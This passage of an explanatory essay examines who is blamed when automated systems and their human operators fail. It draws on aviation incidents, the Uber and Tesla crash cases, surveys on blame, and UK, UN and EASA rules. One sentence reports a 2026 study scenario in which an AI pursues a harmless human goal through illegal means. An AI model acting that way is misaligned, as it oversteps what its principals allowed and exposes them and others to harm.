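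A report of a successful recovery can omit the information the next crew needs. The earlier 737 MAX incident happened the night before the Lion Air crash, on the same aircraft (Kahn and colleagues mistakenly place it on another). MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, helped the crew work out what to do. They cut the power to the tail's motor and flew on to Jakarta. In the maintenance log, the captain reported the faulty speed and altitude readings, but not that he had needed to cut the power. The next crew took off in the morning without knowing how the previous crew had regained control.

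## Who is held responsible: surveys, court cases and rules

Accident investigators can list several causes without blaming anyone, but journalists, prosecutors and juries usually have to blame someone, and the operator is the easiest person to find. Surveys, court cases and regulations show whether people consider what the operator could actually have done.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares a machine's operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation even if nobody planned it.

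One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. A presidential commission later described faults in the control room and the plant's management, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

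Elish found the same emphasis in American coverage of Air France flight 447. CNN began with the pilots' confusion and only later mentioned that Airbus already knew its speed sensors were icing up and had started to replace them. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, television stations repeatedly showed a video of the test driver looking down. The day after the crash, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault. Federal investigators did not publish even their preliminary report until two months later.

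Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not tell that the machine was malfunctioning unless a patient complained of pain. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which the operator seems to have had a chance to act.

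She chose her cases to explain the idea, so they cannot show how common it is. Calling blame "misattributed" also requires judging how much the operator deserved. The operators at Three Mile Island did shut off the pumps, and Uber's test driver was streaming a television programme. To find out whether working with a machine changes how much blame a person gets, researchers need to compare the same mistake made with a machine partner and with a human one.

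### When driver and car both make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) compares the blame people assign to human and machine drivers. Participants read about a car with a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who watched and was supposed to correct mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. A machine driver with a human supervisor resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and the reverse resembles a Toyota system that overrides the driver in an emergency.

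In some stories the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. People blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, with no reliable difference between humans and machines. In other stories the primary driver kept heading for a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. The table gives average ratings, from 0 to 100, that combine blame and causal responsibility. They come from the first study, of 786 Americans, in Awad, Levine and colleagues' *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper.

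| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Rating of primary driver | Rating of secondary driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

When both had failed, people blamed the human more than the machine. But a human who supervised a machine got almost as much blame as one who supervised another human (73 against 74). The machine's blame rating was 11 to 15 points lower with a human partner than with another machine. This supports only half of Elish's idea, because the human supervisor did not take on the blame that the machine lost.

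The gap between human and machine also shrank as the studies became more realistic. It was about 17 points in the first two studies. It fell to 11 when participants read what looked like a newspaper article, and to 2.6 when a polling company showed such articles to 2,000 people representative of the US population. The last gap is statistically significant but very small on a 100-point scale.

Awad and colleagues predict that juries will be biased towards clearing carmakers when both driver and car have failed, and that governments may therefore need to set safety standards themselves. Such standards may be justified, but a gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence of a bias that would change verdicts. Jurors also hear expert witnesses and argue with one another for days, whereas the participants read a short story alone.

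People even assign some responsibility to passengers. In the second study, participants gave the human in a fully automated car an average of 33 points for failing to avoid a pedestrian, although the car was the only driver. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 people, who held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than passengers in ordinary taxis for the same injury. Their reason was that someone who uses a driverless car should foresee what might happen, although they did not think the occupants had more control. It is fair to expect such foresight from an owner, who chose the car and could have read about its faults, but a robotaxi passenger has hardly more choice than any other taxi passenger.

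### A teammate at the bank

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*) found a similar effect in four studies with 1,801 people. Their scenarios concern bank lending, not vehicles. Two teammates process loan applications, and an audit finds that the team did something wrong, but nothing indicates which teammate caused it. One teammate is always human, and the other is an AI system or a second employee. Participants divided the responsibility with a slider, where 100 meant it all belonged to the first human.

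| What the team did | Whom participants judged | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against applicants (study 1) | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified clients' finances (study 2) | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Misnumbered files (study 2) | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Lent more than clients could repay (study 3) | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminated against applicants (study 4) | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
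| Discriminated against applicants (study 4) | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |

People gave the human 7 to 13 more points of responsibility when the teammate was an AI, even when they were judging themselves. (A summary table in the paper gives 14 for the falsified finances, but the averages in the text and the study's overall effect both fit 13.) But in the first study, they gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility.

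A single slider takes a point from the AI for every point it gives the human, so the result cannot show whether people think worse of the human or only better of the AI. Awad and colleagues collected separate ratings, which suggest that people only think better of the AI, at least for cars.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less free to choose what it does. In their second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, using the same kind of slider, so their first answer could have influenced their second.

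These studies measured whom people blame when they know almost nothing about who did what, which is also the public's position in the first days after a crash. They do not show whether people would still tend to blame the human after learning that the human could not have prevented the error.

### Why some studies find more blame for the machine

Peng Liu and Yong Du's *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation* (2022) compared crashes that the automation caused with crashes that the human caused while the two were sharing the driving. People blamed the automation and its creators more for the automation's crash than they blamed the human for the human's crash.

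The designs differ in two main ways. Liu and Du's participants judged a crash with one culprit, while Awad and colleagues found the gap in stories where both partners had failed. Liu and Du also compared one crash with another, while Awad and colleagues compared the two partners within the same crash. A person might be more alarmed by a machine that causes a crash than by a human who does, and still give most of the blame to a human who was supposed to catch the machine's mistake and missed it.

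That explanation is incomplete, because Awad and colleagues also tested crashes with one culprit and found no extra blame for machines. In their first study, a machine that swerved wrongly got 84 points and a human who did so got 87. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, covers driving, medical and military decisions in which human and machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other. In its first two studies, people blamed whichever one had broken a norm, whether human or machine.

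People clearly blame the AI more than the human in one kind of case, where the human sets a harmless goal and the AI uses illegal means to achieve it. Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) read about such a case, in which the human had not failed to supervise anything, and rated the AI higher on both causality and blame.

So the duty to supervise may matter more than whether the partner at fault is a machine. A direct test would keep the crash and both partners' behaviour the same and change only whether the human had been told to supervise.

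### Do people excuse a driver who could not react?

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people with driving licences about a driver's ability as well as blame. In every story, a car drove itself well for a long time, then suddenly signalled the driver to take over, and the driver failed to do so and crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, had chosen to do something else (such as look for a podcast), or had started daydreaming.

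Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they did not blame the driver less. For every 10 points lower they rated the driver's ability, they assigned an estimated 0.7 points less blame, which is not significantly different from zero. In every version, they blamed the driver far more than the car or its manufacturer. Many explained that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have known what the manual required.

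The participants' answers are more reasonable than they may seem, because distraction is a failure to do the job. If someone cannot react because he is reading the news, most of us would hold him responsible for deciding to start reading. The daydreamers are a better test, since nobody decides to daydream, and they got about as much blame as the others. But Beckers and colleagues are not sure that participants considered this difference in intention. A better study would describe an attentive driver and vary how much warning the car gives, from ten seconds to the 0.2 seconds that Uber's test driver had. If people blamed a driver with 0.2 seconds of warning as much as one with ten, that would be strong evidence that they ignore the ability to react.

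An experiment with a medical scenario suggests that people judge an operator's responsibility by whether the operator has a role, not by how much control the role gives. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes an AI system that wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority, and the patient dies. In different versions, a nurse had to approve each decision, could only step in when necessary, or had no part once the system was running. The 260 participants rated the nurse's responsibility about the same in the first two versions, and very differently in the third. Weapons experts, by contrast, treat the difference between approving and vetoing as fundamental.

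A second experiment, with 520 people, varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions from the Delft theory of meaningful human control. When it did not, people put more blame on the hospital's board and the IT staff who had designed the system, but the amount of blame they put on the nurse did not differ significantly.

### The Uber test driver's plea

Courts can examine evidence about what a particular operator could have done, but many cases end before that happens. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for Herzberg's death. The company had already settled with members of her family. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

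Only the operator was convicted, although federal investigators had also found serious faults in Uber's software and in its oversight of test drivers. Elish warned about this pattern, but Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition assumes, because she could have put the phone away. Her plea meant that no jury decided how far Uber's choices had made her inattention likely.

Criminal law makes this outcome more likely. A prosecutor must prove that a particular defendant was reckless or negligent, and video of a driver looking at a phone is simple evidence. A company's failure may consist of small decisions by thirty people, none of whom was obviously reckless. In California in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people. Its driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and also received probation.

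### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Civil courts can divide fault. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

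McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who then took Tesla to trial. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had monitored drivers poorly and had oversold the system. Tesla argued that no car available at the time could have prevented the crash and that McGee had caused it. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

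In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver, McGee, 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set the victims' compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal. The appeal would go to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, which could reduce the award or order a new trial.

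The jury's division of responsibility fits fairly well with the evidence about what each side could control. McGee chose to look for his phone while pressing the accelerator, and he could easily have done otherwise. Tesla could not stop him from dropping the phone, but in the years it spent designing the system, it could have prevented Autopilot from working on that road. The NTSB had recommended such restrictions in 2017.

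The verdict also counts against the prediction that juries will clear manufacturers when driver and car have both failed, although it is only one case. In 2023, two California juries had found for Tesla in cases about other Autopilot crashes. Many more cases settle privately, and a company has good reason to settle the ones it expects to lose. Public verdicts are therefore a poor guide to how often courts would hold manufacturers responsible.

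### Rules for cars

A legislature can assign responsibility before any crash happens, as Britain's did in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 for cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and does not commit a driving offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. Instead, the company behind the system answers to a regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation.

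The user-in-charge keeps some duties, such as making sure the car is insured and roadworthy. They must also take over if the car signals them to and gives them enough time. The immunity ends when that time runs out, or earlier if they take control. The government planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

The act makes responsibility depend on control much more explicitly than the surveys or the criminal cases do. But it counts a car as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor it in order to intervene immediately, so drivers of level 2 cars get no immunity, even for a failure that few people could have caught. The act helps them only indirectly, by making it an offence to market an unauthorised system in a way that could lead people to think it drives itself.

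The United Nations vehicle regulations, which many countries in Europe and Asia apply, set technical conditions for approving a car and leave national law to determine who is to blame.

| | Regulation 171, for level 2 systems | Regulation 157, for level 3 lane keeping on motorways |
|---|---|---|
| What the driver must do | Watch the road and stay ready to act | Take over when the car asks |
| What the car must check | Whether the driver is still engaged, including where they are looking | Whether the driver is available to take over |
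| If the driver does not respond | Escalate its warnings, then stop | Continue driving for at least 10 seconds in ordinary cases, then stop safely |
| If a collision is about to happen | The driver remains responsible for reacting | The car must brake or swerve by itself |

Ten seconds is much longer than drivers needed on average in the takeover experiments, although it would be too short for some of them. A level 3 car must also deal with sudden dangers itself, so the driver does not have to react faster than people can. Bainbridge had recommended the same division of labour.

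Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, requires the car to prompt a driver who looks away for more than a few seconds. This is an improvement on checking only for force on the steering wheel, which Tesla drivers learned to supply with a knee. But monitoring where drivers look does not show whether they understand what is happening on the road. The regulation makes drivers more likely to do their job of supervising the car, though it does less to establish that people can do it.

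### The captain's authority

Aviation has a simpler rule. Under US regulations, as Elish quotes them, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. The international rules of the air make the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not". In an emergency, that pilot may break other rules if safety requires it.

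In principle, this matches responsibility to control well, because a captain can refuse to take off, switch off the autopilot or divert to another airport, and has years of training in when to do so. But the match depends on what the manufacturer tells pilots. The captain of Lion Air flight 610 had final authority over an aircraft whose manuals did not mention the software that was pushing its nose down.

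Elish points to a related problem in how regulators certify autopilots. They treat an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control, but nobody certifies that the pilot and autopilot work well together. If the autopilot gives the pilot that time and the pilot then fails to recover, the certified equipment has not malfunctioned, so the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

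The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that distinguishes systems that assist a person (level 1), systems that work with a person as a team (level 2) and more advanced automation (level 3). Level 2 has two versions. In "cooperation", the system carries out tasks for a person who keeps full authority over it. In "collaboration", the two pursue a shared goal and the person has only partial authority. Companies have to consider how the person and the system will share information and whether the person can understand the system's output in time to use it. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed AI specifications based on this work.

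The guidance covers equipment approval and does not change the captain's legal position. This could become awkward with collaborative systems, because a captain with partial authority over a decision would still have full responsibility for the flight.

EASA was more cautious about removing a pilot. Manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise, with more automation to help, while the other rested. A study for the agency concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A pilot alone might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. The resting pilot might need several minutes to wake up fully and understand an emergency.

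The agency first asked whether one person could do the job, rather than approving the idea and simply declaring the remaining pilot responsible. Regulators did not ask for comparable evidence before millions of drivers began supervising level 2 cars, although those drivers have had far less training than pilots.

### One glance, several answers

Most survey participants would probably blame the driver who looked away for two seconds at the roadworks more than the car. Beckers and colleagues' evidence suggests that it would make little difference if they thought he had been unable to react. A prosecutor might drop the case, because a two-second glance is much weaker evidence of negligence than watching a television programme on a phone. A civil jury might assign the manufacturer some of the fault if its engineers knew about the problem with faint markings and could have prevented the system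 from operating there.

In Britain, a driver who looks away while using a driving system that the government has not authorised as self-driving could face a charge of careless driving. If the same car had been authorised and had given no request to take over, looking away would not have been a driving offence. The driver's reactions would be equally slow in both cases, but only the authorised car would have had to be shown, before it was sold, to cope without the driver.

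Of these, only the civil jury would have a reason to examine in detail what both he and the company could have done. Even a jury would have only one crash to judge from, which is too little to calculate Douer and Meyer's score. It would also reach its verdict years after the injury, and only if the motorcyclist could afford to sue and refused to settle.
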